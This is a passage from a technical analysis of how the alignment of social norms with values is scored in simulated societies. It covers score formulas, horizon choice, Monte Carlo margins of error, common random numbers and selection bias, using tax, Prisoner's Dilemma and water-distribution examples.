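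The algebra and the diagnosis of loops both carry over to the alignment score, and the second half of the theorem has a counterpart. Suppose two routes of equal length share a start and an end, but their preferences have different sums. A norm that forces people along one route and a norm that forces them along the other then get the same result on every final-state score but different step-change scores. The two forms therefore agree for all paths the norms might produce only if the preferences add up (own derivation).

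The guarantee from Ng and colleagues doesn't carry over to the alignment score. They add the difference in potential to a reward that already defines the task. Over an endless discounted future, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so they don't affect which policy is best. The alignment score has no other reward underneath, so if the differences dropped out in the same way, every norm would get the same score. Norms get different scores because the path stops after $l$ steps, which leaves the last grade in the sum.

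Adding a term $g(s')-g(s)$ to a preference function can therefore change the ranking of norms. The term changes each norm's score by $(\mathbb{E}[g(s_l)]-\mathbb{E}[g(s_0)])/l$, which differs between norms that lead to different final states (own derivation).

### Paths of different lengths

With a fixed horizon, every path has the same number of steps. But some processes stop by themselves, for instance when a traveller arrives or a company goes bankrupt, and then the averaging can be done in two ways. The 2019 definition pools all the transitions from all the paths and takes one average. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the measure for Markov decision processes and average within each path first:

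$$D=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathsf{Prf}\big(p_I[d],p_F[d]\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of paths and $|p|$ is the number of steps in path $p$. Suppose a norm allows two paths. One has a single step with a preference of −0.8, and the other has nine steps with a preference of 0.2 each. Pooling all ten steps gives $(-0.8+1.8)/10=+0.10$, so the norm is aligned with the value. Averaging each path first, then averaging the two results, gives $(-0.8+0.2)/2=-0.30$, so the norm is misaligned (own calculation).

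Barez and Torr describe their result as the average over all transitions in all paths. The pooled formula gives that average, but theirs gives it only when every sampled path has the same length, as Sierra and colleagues recommend for practical calculations.

When paths differ in length, whether it is better to pool the steps or average path by path depends on why some paths are short. If the one-step path is short because it ends in disaster, and both paths are equally likely, the probability of disaster is one half. Averaging path by path gives the disaster that same weight, while pooling gives it only a tenth because no steps follow it.

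But averaging path by path has a drawback of its own when the preferences are differences between grades. Each path then contributes its total change divided by its length, so a quick change counts for more than a slow one of the same size. Suppose that one path falls from 0 to −0.4 in a single step, and an equally likely one rises from 0 to 0.8 in eight. On average, the society ends up 0.2 better off. The pooled score is +0.022, but the path-by-path score is −0.075 (own calculation). Pooling always gets the sign of the average change right, because it reduces to

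$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_{end}-f_0]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{length}]}.$$

Even so, pooling can rank norms differently from the final-state form. A norm that always lifts the society from 0 to 0.4 in two steps scores 0.1, and one that always lifts it from 0 to 0.8 in eight steps scores only 0.05 (own calculation). When paths differ in length, a designer who cares about where the society ends up has to use the final-state form directly.

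A third option is to add up the scores without dividing by the length. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the alignment of a path as the sum of the rewards, one for each state and the action taken in it. In its example of choosing a route by car, the fast route has an alignment of −1.8 with efficiency and the slower one −2.1, since travel time counts negatively. Suppose the fast route consists of two road segments at −0.9 each and the slower one of three at −0.7 each. Only the sum makes sense for travel time, because the average would favour the slower route, whose individual segments are quicker (own calculation).

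When rewards are positive, the sum has the opposite fault, because a path can gain alignment just by being longer. A society that spends twenty years in a mildly good state would score higher than one that spends five years in an excellent state, even if the second simulation stopped early for reasons unrelated to the norm.

### Giving some steps more weight

All the averages so far weight early and late steps equally. Sierra and colleagues suggest that one might give more weight to states in the distant future, because they might be more important. Montes and Sierra (2020) mention the opposite practice, used in other fields, of discounting distant transitions. Neither paper shows how such weights would affect the score.

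Take two paths of two steps that both go from a grade of 0 to a grade of 0.8. One improves in the first step and then stays at 0.8. The other stays at 0 and improves only in the second step. The table gives the weighted sum of the changes, leaving out the factor of one half (own calculation):

| Weights on the two steps | Early improvement | Late improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1/2, 1/2) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
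| Discounted (2/3, 1/3) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Heavier on the later step (1/3, 2/3) | 0.27 | 0.53 |

With more weight on the later step, the norm that makes people wait scores twice as high as the one that helps them at once, although both lead to the same final state. The general formula shows why. For weights $w_1,\dots,w_l$, the weighted sum of the changes is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{l} w_d\,(f_d-f_{d-1}) = w_l f_l - w_1 f_0+\sum_{d=1}^{l-1}(w_d-w_{d+1})\,f_d.$$

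If the weights grow over time, $w_d-w_{d+1}$ is negative, so every intermediate state has a negative weight and better intermediate states lower the score. Someone who cares about the distant future wouldn't want this. She should put the growing weights on the grades of the states instead. In the example, that gives 0.80 for the early improvement and 0.53 for the late one.

Discounting works better with changes. The weights shrink over time, so the intermediate states have positive weights, and the score becomes a mixture of the final-state and path-average forms. Under a discount, it is better for an improvement to come sooner. Some people would defend this because benefits now are more certain than benefits later, but it also means that a harm to a later generation counts for less than the same harm today. Weights on states that grow over time suit the opposite view, that the world people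 leave behind matters most. The final-state form is the extreme case, with all the weight on the last state.

In the 2019 paper, Sierra and colleagues also suggest that the variance of the preferences could be informative, since someone might prefer steady progress to a series of ups and downs. In 2020, Montes and Sierra likewise suggest looking for large surges or drops. The moral idea is that people need stability to plan their lives, and an average doesn't show how insecure they have been.

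Subtracting the variance from the average would penalise instability, but it can rank a norm that makes things steadily worse above one that improves them overall, because a steady decline has no variance. Suppose one norm produces changes of 0.5, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.3, and another produces a change of −0.05 at every step. The first has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.16, so it scores −0.06. The second has a variance of zero, so it scores higher, at −0.05 (own calculation). Giving the variance less weight would fix this example, and penalising only the falls would come closer to what people fear about instability.

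### Harm along the way

The final-state form leaves out harm that people suffer before the end. Two reforms that lead to the same prosperous society get the same score, even if one of them leads there through years of hunger. The step-change form has the same flaw whenever the preferences add up, because the recovery from hunger fully cancels the fall into it. Going back to the 2019 formula therefore doesn't solve the problem, even though that formula includes every step.

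Montes and Sierra could reply that the designer decides what a state contains. If the state records how many people have gone hungry so far, $f$ can still grade that hunger at the end. More generally, the final-state form can reproduce the path-average form if the state keeps a running total of past grades, and the minimum if it keeps the lowest grade so far (own derivation). But the designer has to think of this in advance. The states of the tax model keep no such record, so an honest agent who is destitute for nine steps and recovers in the tenth has the same effect on the score as one with steady wealth.

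A more direct solution is to take the minimum over the path, which scores a policy by its worst step, so later good years cannot make up for a terrible one. However, the minimum ignores how long bad conditions last. One bad step followed by nine excellent ones gets the same score as ten equally bad ones. If the minimum includes the starting state, no norm can score above that state, so every norm scores badly when the society starts out in misery.

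In *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024) score a path by the average grade of its states. They also limit how bad things may get, because they argue that some paths should be inadmissible however good their average is. For example, when distributing water in a drought, a plan that at some point leaves people without enough water for their basic needs should be ruled out, even if it is equitable on average.

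They test this with a simulated tanker truck that carries up to 60,000 litres from a reservoir to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. The value is equity, and the grade of a state is 1 minus the Gini index of water per person. The simplest policy always takes the action that leads to the most equitable next state. A second policy may choose any action that leads to a state graded within 0.1 of the best available, and it learns which of these actions gives the highest long-run average. A third does the same but also receives a penalty during training whenever equity drops below 0.7.

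In the main test, the step-by-step policy reached an average equity of only 0.71 and never visited the smallest village. The second policy averaged 0.84 but dropped below the threshold once. The third averaged 0.81 and stayed above the threshold throughout. The first result shows the danger of judging each step by itself, because the most equitable next step repeatedly led to a less equitable future.

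The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the main test suggests. Across 1,000 random starting states, the second and third policies did about equally well, averaging about 0.82 and falling below the threshold in about 5.6% of steps. A clear difference appeared only when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues narrowed the permitted actions to those within 0.01 of the best, without retraining. The second policy then fell below the threshold in at least 18% of steps, against 3.6% for the third. The threshold is also only a target, because from some starting states no action would reach 0.7 in the next step.

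A more basic problem is that the threshold limits inequality, while the argument for it was about thirst. If all 2,335 people had one litre each, equity would be perfect. If the village of 25 had no water and everyone else had equal amounts, equity would still be 0.99. As many as 700 people could go without water before the grade fell below 0.7 (own calculation). The third policy did deliver water to every village, but the rule didn't require it to. To rule out the plans that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object to, the rule would have to set a minimum number of litres per person, such as the 100 litres per day that they cite as the Spanish minimum, and leave equity to the average.

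## Choosing how many steps to follow

The 2019 definition averages over all the paths in the world with the norm in force, and most worlds have infinitely many. A single action that leads back to the state it started from is enough, because each number of repetitions gives a different path. The formula then divides one infinite sum by another, and the result depends on the order in which one adds the paths.

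Suppose a society moves at its first step to either a good state or a bad one and stays there. The preference function grades the state after each step, with 0.5 for the good state and −0.5 for the bad one. For every length, one path from the start goes to the good state and one goes to the bad state. If the paths to each state are added from shortest to longest, one good path and one bad path at a time, the average grade per step is 0. If two good paths are added for every bad one, the average approaches 0.3, even though every path is eventually included (own calculation). The definition doesn't specify which order to use.

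If the preferences are differences between grades, adding the paths in order of length gives a definite but useless answer, because every norm scores 0. The changes along a path can never add up to more than 1, while the number of steps to divide by grows without limit (own derivation).

Sierra and colleagues suggest restricting paths to a fixed length $l$, the horizon, and say this is especially useful in infinite state spaces. The example above needs it too, although it has only three states. In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra say they exclude infinite transition systems by treating all paths as finite. But a loop still produces a finite path of every length, so the number of paths is infinite unless their length is capped.

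### Why ten?

The worked examples in the 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers all follow ten transitions. Sierra and colleagues give no reason for the number in 2019. In the 2020 paper, it is the number of rounds in the game. In 2022, Montes and Sierra fix the length "for computational convenience" and give it as 10 in an appendix, among the settings of their search algorithm. None of the three papers includes a test with another number. Barez and Torr do not say how many steps to follow, and their example compares an endless loop with a path of two steps.

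Following fewer steps takes less computation. A full search of the tax model can test 50,000 candidate tax systems with 500 paths each. At ten steps per path, that makes 250 million transitions, and doubling the number of steps doubles the work (own calculation). But the number of steps can also change which option scores higher. In the 2020 game, suppose α plays tit-for-tat after a random first round and β cares about personal gain. Over one round, β scores 1/3 by defecting and −1/3 by cooperating. Over two rounds, always defecting and always cooperating tie, and from three rounds on, always cooperating scores higher (own calculation).

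### Two norms under three forms

The same thing can happen to norms. Suppose two norms start from a state with a grade of 0. Norm P raises the grade to 0.6 at once and holds it there. Norm Q adds 0.1 at every step until the grade reaches 1.0, where it stays. P might be a cash payment to poor families and Q a school programme. The table gives their scores at different horizons (own calculation):

| Steps | Final-state: P | Q | Path-average: P | Q | Step-change: P | Q |
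|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

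Under the final-state form, P leads through step 5, the two tie at step 6, and Q leads from step 7. Under the path-average form, P stays ahead through step 11, because its grades over the first five steps add up to 1.5 more than Q's, and Q doesn't make up that difference until step 12. At the customary ten steps, Q therefore scores higher under the final-state form and P scores higher under the path-average form.

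The step-change form ranks P and Q in the same order as the final-state form, but its scores change differently with the number of steps, $l$. Once a norm has had its full effect, adding steps leaves the total unchanged, so the score shrinks in proportion to $1/l$. Q scores 0.050 over ten steps and 0.005 over a hundred, although the society spends the extra ninety steps in a perfect state.

### What the shrinking does to a score

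Step-change scores over different horizons therefore cannot be compared directly. P scores 0.060 over five steps and Q scores 0.050 over ten, but the society ends with a grade of 0.6 under P and 1.0 under Q. When the preferences are differences between grades, multiplying each score by $2l$ gives the total change in the grade, which is 0.6 for P and 1.0 for Q.

A score may also be near zero only because the horizon was long. Barez and Torr give the example of a self-driving car that follows one of two norms. If it always drives slowly, it stays safe and scores 0. If it drives fast when safe, it can go from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and then to an accident, a change of −0.4. That path scores −0.30 over its two steps. If the simulation continues with the car still wrecked, there are no further changes, so the score becomes −0.06 over ten steps and −0.006 over a hundred (own calculation),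 close to the 0 for always driving slowly.

Preferences that don't come from grades can shrink at a different rate. Under Equation 10, the 2019 formula for personal gain, a player who earns something in every round scores 0.293 over ten rounds and 0.052 over a hundred, even though her average earnings per round are the same (own calculation).

The shrinking doesn't make a ranking harder to detect when the scores come from a random sample of paths, because dividing by $2l$ reduces the sampling error and the gap between the norms by the same factor. It is a bigger problem when a fixed cut-off decides which scores count as tied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where α always cooperates, the incremental tax leads by 0.0026 over ten rounds and by about 0.0003 over a hundred (own calculation). With a tolerance of 0.001, the tax would be preferred over ten rounds but tied over a hundred.

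Montes and Sierra (2021) recommend ending the search for the best norms early once a candidate scores close to 1. This cut-off works for the final-state form. A step-change score built from grades can't exceed $1/l$ over $l$ steps, or 0.1 over ten steps, so a search that used it would never end early (own derivation).

### Societies that settle, swing or drift

Following more steps is harmless if the society settles down. A society with random transitions never stops changing state along any single path, but the probability of being in each state can converge, and the final-state score then approaches a fixed number.

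Suppose a society is either in a good state, graded 1, or in a bad one, graded −1. At each step, it moves from good to bad with a probability of 10% and from bad to good with a probability of 30%. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time in the good state, so the final-state score approaches 0.5. If the society starts in the good state, the score is 0.503 after ten steps. If both probabilities are ten times smaller, the long-run score is the same, but the score after ten steps is still 0.83 (own calculation). Ten steps are therefore enough to approximate the long-run score for the first society, but not for the second.

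The tax model seems to be of the first kind, at least for equality under the rules optimised for it. Leaving out evaders and tracking the average honest agent in each wealth group, the gap between the richest and poorest groups falls from 80 to 52, 31, 18 and 8 in the first four steps (own calculation). Ten steps are therefore enough for this levelling. Slower rules might have reached an equally good state by step 30, but a search based only on step 10 would have missed them.

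A society that swings between states is harder to score. One norm might pay benefits every second month, so that the grade is 0.8 in months with a payment and −0.4 in the others, while a rival norm pays smaller amounts every month and keeps the grade at 0.3. If the first payment comes in month 1, the first norm's final-state score is 0.8 after nine months, −0.4 after ten and 0.8 after eleven, so the ranking by this score changes every month. The first norm's path-average score approaches 0.2, and the rival's is higher from month 6 on (own calculation).

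Chance can dampen such swings in the final-state score. If each month has a 10% probability of repeating the previous month's state instead of switching, the paths gradually stop being in the same state at the same time. The expected grade therefore also approaches 0.2, and after ten months it is 0.14 instead of −0.4 (own calculation). But people on every path still go through good and bad months.

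Searching for the best rules can make the problem worse. If rules are scored only at a fixed last step, the search favours those under which the society happens to be doing well at that step, even if it does badly in the months on either side. Averaging over one or more whole cycles removes this advantage, so a long-run average is safer than the final state whenever the society might swing between good and bad periods.

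In a drifting society, states never repeat. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, get richer every round, but a grade that depends only on ratios can still settle. When α always cooperates and β chooses at random, the average inequality approaches 0.600 without tax and 0.571 under the incremental tax. The two norms tie after one round, the incremental tax is ahead after two, and the gap after ten is 0.026, close to its limit of 0.029 (own calculation). The ten rounds used in the 2019 paper were enough here, although Sierra and colleagues don't check this.

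### The standard criteria

The theory of Markov decision processes has three usual ways to value a stream of rewards. One of these, the finite-horizon criterion, adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and may include a separate reward for the last state. The final-state form of the alignment score is the special case in which only that last reward counts. The path-average form is the total of the grades divided by the number of steps.

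The discounted criterion follows the path forever. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and weights that add up to 1, the score is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,d-1}\,\mathbb{E}[f_d],$$

where $f_d$ is the grade after step $d$. P scores 0.60 for every $\gamma$. Q scores 0.45 if $\gamma$ is 0.8 and 0.65 if it is 0.9, and the two norms tie at about 0.88 (own calculation). Discounting therefore doesn't spare the designer the choice of a horizon, because $\gamma$ now does the work of $l$.

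The discounted score can also be read as the expected grade on the day a norm is repealed, when its duration is unknown and the authority repeals it with probability $1-\gamma$ at the end of each step (own derivation). This is the final-state form with a random horizon, and it suits norms well. Q is better if the risk of repeal is below about 12% per step, and P is better if it is higher.

The average-reward criterion takes the average over $l$ steps and lets $l$ grow without bound. In a model with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, this average always has a limit, even if the society keeps moving between states forever. The limit is 0.6 for P, 1.0 for Q and 0.2 for the norm with payments every second month. The criterion's weakness is that it ignores any finite period at the start, so Q would still score 1.0 if it took a thousand years to work. It suits norms that are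 meant to stay in force much longer than the society takes to settle. The step-change form has no useful counterpart, because its limit is 0 for every norm when the preferences are differences between grades.

### Checking the horizon

A designer can check how much the horizon affects the score with little extra computation. A simulated path of 100 steps also contains a path of every shorter length, so one set of simulations gives the score for every $l$ up to 100, and the designer can plot these scores as one curve per norm. Montes and Sierra have published short videos of every intermediate state on a sample path for each of their four sets of tax rules. The curves would show the average over all the sampled paths and whether the score is still changing at step 10. For four sets of rules with 500 paths each, a horizon of 100 takes 200,000 transitions, less than a thousandth of the number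 in the full search (own calculation).

The designer should report the steps at which the curves cross. For P and Q, Q overtakes P at step 7 when norms are scored by the final state, and at step 12 when they are scored by the path average. If the curves for the best candidates cross near the horizon of the search, the designer should repeat the search with another horizon, because the first search may have discarded norms that score higher at later steps.

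To choose between the horizons, the designer has to know how much time a step represents. The 2,880 steps of the Barcelona poverty simulation, for example, cover four months. Montes and Sierra don't say whether a step of their tax model is a month or a year, so readers can't tell whether the optimal taxes are meant for ten months or ten years.

Once the length of a step is set, $l$ should match the period the norm will be in force. In the algorithm by Riad and colleagues, the regulator chooses new norms after every step, so a ten-step score would not describe any of the sets of norms it chooses. If a norm's effects will outlast it, as with a school programme that a later government cancels, the simulation can continue under the rules expected to follow. If the period is uncertain, the designer can give a range. For example, if P and Q are due to last between five and eight steps, neither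 is better by the final state over the whole range, so the choice depends on how likely the norm is to last past step 6.

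## Estimating the score from sampled paths

Most models have too many paths to list, so the designer simulates a random sample of them and averages their scores, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. The average changes slightly from one sample to the next, and the change may be larger than the difference between two norms' scores.

### The procedure

1. Fix the normative system with all its parameters, the function for the value, the horizon $l$ and the way the agents behave.
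2. Draw a start state. In the tax model, this means drawing a random wealth for each of the 200 agents.
3. Simulate $l$ transitions, drawing the agents' actions and any chance events with the probabilities in the model.
4. Score the path. This gives a single number, $Y_i$, for path $i$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random numbers until there are $x$ path scores.
6. Average them: $\;\overline{Y} = \frac{1}{x}\sum_{i=1}^{x} Y_i$.
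7. Report the average with a margin of error.

If a designer draws one start state and reuses it for every path, the score applies only to that starting society. The margin of error won't include how much the score differs for other starting societies.

Sierra and colleagues sample 20,000 games of ten rounds each. These games contain 200,000 transitions but only 20,000 independent observations, because each round starts from the wealth that earlier rounds produced. Sierra and colleagues divide the sum of all preferences by $x \times l$, the number of transitions, which could suggest that every transition counts as a separate observation.

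Treating transitions as independent can make the margin of error look too small or too large. Suppose a norm sends a society at its first step to a state graded 0.5 or one graded −0.5, with equal probability, and the society stays there. If the designer averages the grades over 500 paths of ten steps, the 95% margin is 0.044, but treating the 5,000 transitions as independent gives 0.014. In the first row of the Prisoner's Dilemma table, the same assumption makes the margin about five times too large (own calculation), because a jump in inequality early in the game tends to shrink in later rounds, so the changes partly cancel.

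### Two margins of error

Montes and Sierra ask for a "sufficiently large random sample" in their 2022 article, without saying how large that is. One answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers that lie in a fixed range. For path scores between −1 and 1, it limits the probability that the estimate misses the true score by $\varepsilon$ or more:

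$$\Pr\left(\left|\overline{Y}-\mathsf{Algn}\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{x\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the 95% margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 40}{x}} \approx \frac{2.72}{\sqrt{x}}$$

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many paths. The margin holds for any distribution of path scores, so it must allow for the worst case, in which paths end at either extreme of the scale.

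The other margin uses the spread actually observed in the sample. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the path scores, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{x}$, and the 95% margin is about $1.96\,s/\sqrt{x}$. This is an approximation that works well for large samples. The table compares the two margins for the sample sizes that Sierra, Montes and their colleagues have used (own calculation):

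| Paper | Paths | Hoeffding margin | Margin if the spread is 1 | Margin if the spread is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 500 | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 2020 | 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 2019 | 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The standard deviation of single-path scores can be at most 1 on this scale, and for most norms it will be much smaller. In the first row of the Prisoner's Dilemma table, it is 0.015. With 20,000 paths, the margin of error calculated from that observed standard deviation is about 0.0002, roughly 90 times smaller than the margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

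A designer can tighten Hoeffding's margin by using the range the scores can take. In that row, every path scores between −0.1 and 0, a range 20 times narrower than the full scale, so the margin for 20,000 paths falls from 0.019 to 0.001. Even the guaranteed margin for each score is now smaller than the incremental tax's lead of 0.0026 (own calculation).

Montes and Sierra report no margins or spreads for their tax model, but the scores limit how large the spread can be. A squared path score cannot exceed 1, so if the true score is $\mu$, the variance is at most $1-\mu^2$. For the fairness rules, which score 0.93, the spread is at most 0.37 and the margin for 500 paths is at most about 0.03. For the rules with the highest minimum score, 0.74, the margin is at most about 0.06 (own calculation). Those rules score 0.74 on equality and the product-rule ones score 0.71, and these limits alone don't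 establish that the difference is real.

One of Montes and Sierra's published scores can be checked against an exact value. With the tax rates, the detection rate and the fine all at zero, nobody's wealth changes, so the fairness score is exactly −0.6, the average grade for evaders scattered at random. They report −0.59. The standard error for 500 paths is 0.011, so an error of about 0.01 is expected (own calculation).

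The score can sometimes be computed exactly, without sampling, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) describes a later method in which a program builds a complete game from a description of its rules. Game-theoretic analysis then gives the probability of each outcome, and a designer can average the grades directly, weighting them by those probabilities.

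### Giving both norms the same luck

A designer usually wants to know which of two norms scores higher, and the error in that comparison depends on how the two samples relate to each other. In the first row of the Prisoner's Dilemma table, α always cooperates, β chooses at random, and the incremental tax beats no tax by 0.0026. Suppose the designer simulates 100 games under each norm, with new random choices for β every time. The standard error of the difference is then

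$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0154^2}{100}+\frac{0.0156^2}{100}} \approx 0.0022,$$

almost as large as the gap. The ranking comes out wrong about 12% of the time. With 20 games per norm it is wrong about 30% of the time, and with 500 about 0.4% (own calculation).

Most of this error comes from chance differences in β's choices, not from the taxes. β may happen to defect more often in one set of games than in the other, and more defections mean more inequality under either norm. The designer can remove this source of error by drawing β's ten choices once and playing them under both norms, a technique statisticians call common random numbers.

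The incremental tax is either ahead or tied on every sequence of choices, so the ranking can't reverse, however few games the designer simulates. The sample can still produce a tie if β makes the same choice all ten times in every game.

The size of the gap also becomes much clearer. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1-Y_0)=\mathrm{Var}(Y_1)+\mathrm{Var}(Y_0)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0),$$

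and the last term is zero for independent samples. With the same choices, the two scores rise and fall together almost perfectly, and the spread of the difference drops from 0.022 to 0.0004 per pair of games. A hundred pairs give a gap of 0.0026 with a margin of 0.0001. Independent samples would need about 250,000 games per norm for the same precision (own calculation).

Common random numbers also reveal exact ties, such as the one between no tax and the one-third tax, because the difference is zero in every game. Sierra and colleagues also report ties where the definitions give a strict ranking, and sampling error can't explain those. For example, when both players choose at random, the incremental tax leads by about 0.0045 under Equation 7, which is at least nine times the standard error of the difference with 20,000 games per norm (own calculation).

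In the tax model, the two runs would share each agent's initial wealth and one random number between 0 and 1 for each evader at each step. An evader gets caught if her number is below the detection rate. With rates of 44% and 45%, the same evaders get caught in both runs, except those whose number falls between 0.44 and 0.45. The designer should store the numbers by agent and step. If the program takes the next number from a list instead, one extra draw under one norm shifts all the later numbers, and agents no longer get the same numbers in both runs.

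Using the same random draws for both norms can also make a comparison less precise. Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely, and one norm scores 0.5 in a boom and −0.3 in a slump, while another scores −0.3 in a boom and 0.5 in a slump. The covariance between their scores is then negative, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.80 with shared draws but 0.57 with independent ones (own calculation). The designer can use a small trial run to check whether sharing draws helps or hurts.

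A 2022 result suggests that Montes and Sierra used some such precaution. They test whether adding any one of the four norms to any combination of the others ever lowers the score, and report that for the equality rules it never does. Their published procedure fails a set of rules for any drop, however small. But nine of the 32 comparisons are exact ties, for example because a fine has no effect if nobody gets caught. With a new independent sample for every estimate, noise would make some ties look like drops, and the equality rules would pass only about once in 190 attempts (own calculation). Montes and Sierra may have used common random numbers, rounding or an unstated tolerance. If they used none of these, the test is weak evidence that adding a norm ever lowers the score for the two sets of rules that failed.

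### Why the best score found is too high

A search for the best norms compares thousands of estimates and keeps the highest. Some candidates score well because their sampled paths were lucky, so the winner's estimate is too high on average, an error statisticians call selection bias.

Suppose 100 tax systems all have a true score of 0.90, and the scores of single paths have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 500 paths per system, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.009. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.92 on average. With 50,000 such systems, the most that the 2022 search can test, the highest estimate will be about 0.94 on average (own calculation). This upward bias is smaller when few candidates are close to the best, but a genetic algorithm tends to produce many close candidates because it keeps recombining the highest-scoring ones.

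The 2022 search could select a candidate because chance inflated its estimated score. It stops once an estimate passes 0.9. A candidate with a true score of 0.89 and the same spread has a 13% chance of passing that threshold in a single estimate. With ten such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 76% (own calculation). The search also stops after 50 rounds without a new best candidate, so one greatly inflated estimate can keep better candidates from replacing it before the search ends.

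At each round, the five best candidates replace the worst new ones. Montes and Sierra say this guarantees that the alignment of the best candidate never falls. The recorded score never falls if the program keeps each candidate's estimate from round to round, but a new best candidate may have a lower true score than the previous one. If the program instead simulates the best candidates again at each round, the effect of lucky samples averages out over time, but the recorded score can fall.

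Simulating the winner again on fresh paths and publishing the new estimate avoids selection bias, because those paths played no part in choosing the winner. This takes little computation. Simulating 100,000 fresh paths of ten steps takes a million transitions, or 0.4% of what the full search may use (own calculation). Using common random numbers, such as the same 500 paths for every candidate, makes the comparisons more precise, but the search can then favour rules that happen to suit those paths, so the winner still needs a fresh simulation.

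Montes and Sierra don't mention rescoring their winners. Their published figures allow a partial check, because they also give each set of rules a separate score for equality and for fairness. If the two grades vary independently from path to path, multiplying these scores should give the product-rule score (own calculation):

| Rules optimised for | Equality × fairness | Published product-rule score |
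|---|---|---|
| Equality | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Highest minimum score | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Product rule | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The first three rows agree to within rounding. In the other row, the only one where the search had selected the rules for a high product-rule score, the published figure is higher by more than rounding can explain. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but a correlation between the two grades under those rules could also produce it.

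The credits that Montes and Sierra assign to each norm give a second clue about bias in the published scores. For any set of norms, the credits should add up to the score minus the score without norms. For the product rule, the four published credits add up to 0.83 and the score without norms is −0.22, which implies a score of 0.61. Another table in the article gives the sum as 0.88, which would match the published score of 0.66. For equality and fairness, the credits imply 0.95 and 0.93, exactly as published, so those two scores show no sign of a large bias.

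The credits also vary between calculations. Montes and Sierra published credits for the same equality and fairness rules in 2021, using the same sample size, and two of the eight differ by 0.01 from those in the 2022 article. They don't explain the difference, but sampling noise could easily cause it.

### Disasters that the sample misses

Suppose a norm leads to a disaster on one path in 1,000. The probability that 500 sampled paths contain no disaster is

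$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61.$$

If a disaster occurs on about one path in 1,000, a designer who simulates 500 paths will miss it 61% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs about 3,000 paths. If she finds no disaster in 500, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.6%, or one in 170 (own calculation).

If every ordinary path scores 0.80 and the sample contains no disaster, the observed spread is zero, so the margin based on it is also zero, even though a disaster is possible. Hoeffding's margin is still 0.12 because it allows for outcomes that the sample didn't include.

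A larger sample would find the disaster, but the score would barely change. If the disaster gets the lowest possible grade, −1, the true score is

$$0.999 \times 0.80 + 0.001 \times (-1) = 0.7982,$$

which rounds to 0.80. A rival norm that always leads to a grade of 0.79 and never to a disaster scores lower. If the 500 paths happen to include one disaster, the estimate is 0.796, and the risky norm still wins (own calculation).

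This follows from the scale as well as the averaging. Grades can't go below −1, so an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 can lower a score by at most 0.002, however terrible it is. A designer who considers the disaster far worse than any ordinary loss could give all ordinary states grades close to 1, but the differences between ordinary norms would then become very small too.

It is clearer to report the probability of disaster separately and to set a limit on it. To estimate that probability without a very large sample, the designer can use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. For example, she can raise the probability of the event that causes the disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and count each path with a disaster as one hundredth of a path. Among 500 paths, about 50 will contain a disaster. The standard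 error of the estimated probability falls from 0.0014, which is larger than the probability, to 0.00013 (own calculation). This works only if she already knows which event in the model leads to the disaster.

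## Comparing the score with a world without the norm

Montes and Sierra describe norms as aligned with a value when they lead to better outcomes than having no regulation would. But their formula scores only the outcome under the norms, which the society might have reached without them.

Relative alignment can supply the comparison. Sierra and colleagues define it for any two norms $n_1$ and $n_2$ as

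$$\mathsf{RAlgn}_{n_1/n_2,v}=\mathsf{Algn}_{n_1,v}-\mathsf{Algn}_{n_2,v}.$$

The difference between the alignment scores of two norms, $n_1$ minus $n_2$, lies between −2 and 2 and is positive when $n_1$ is better aligned with the value $v$. If $n_2$ stands for the absence of the norm, the difference measures how much the norm promotes the value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $n_2$ is the no-tax rule. When α always cooperates, the incremental tax has a negative score for equality because the players start equal, but its score is still 0.0026 higher than that of no tax.

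People who evaluate real policies make the same comparison. One of the meanings the World Bank lists for impact evaluation is establishing how indicators behaved with a project compared with how they would have behaved without it. A simulation can be run from the same state with and without the norm, which is impossible with a real society.

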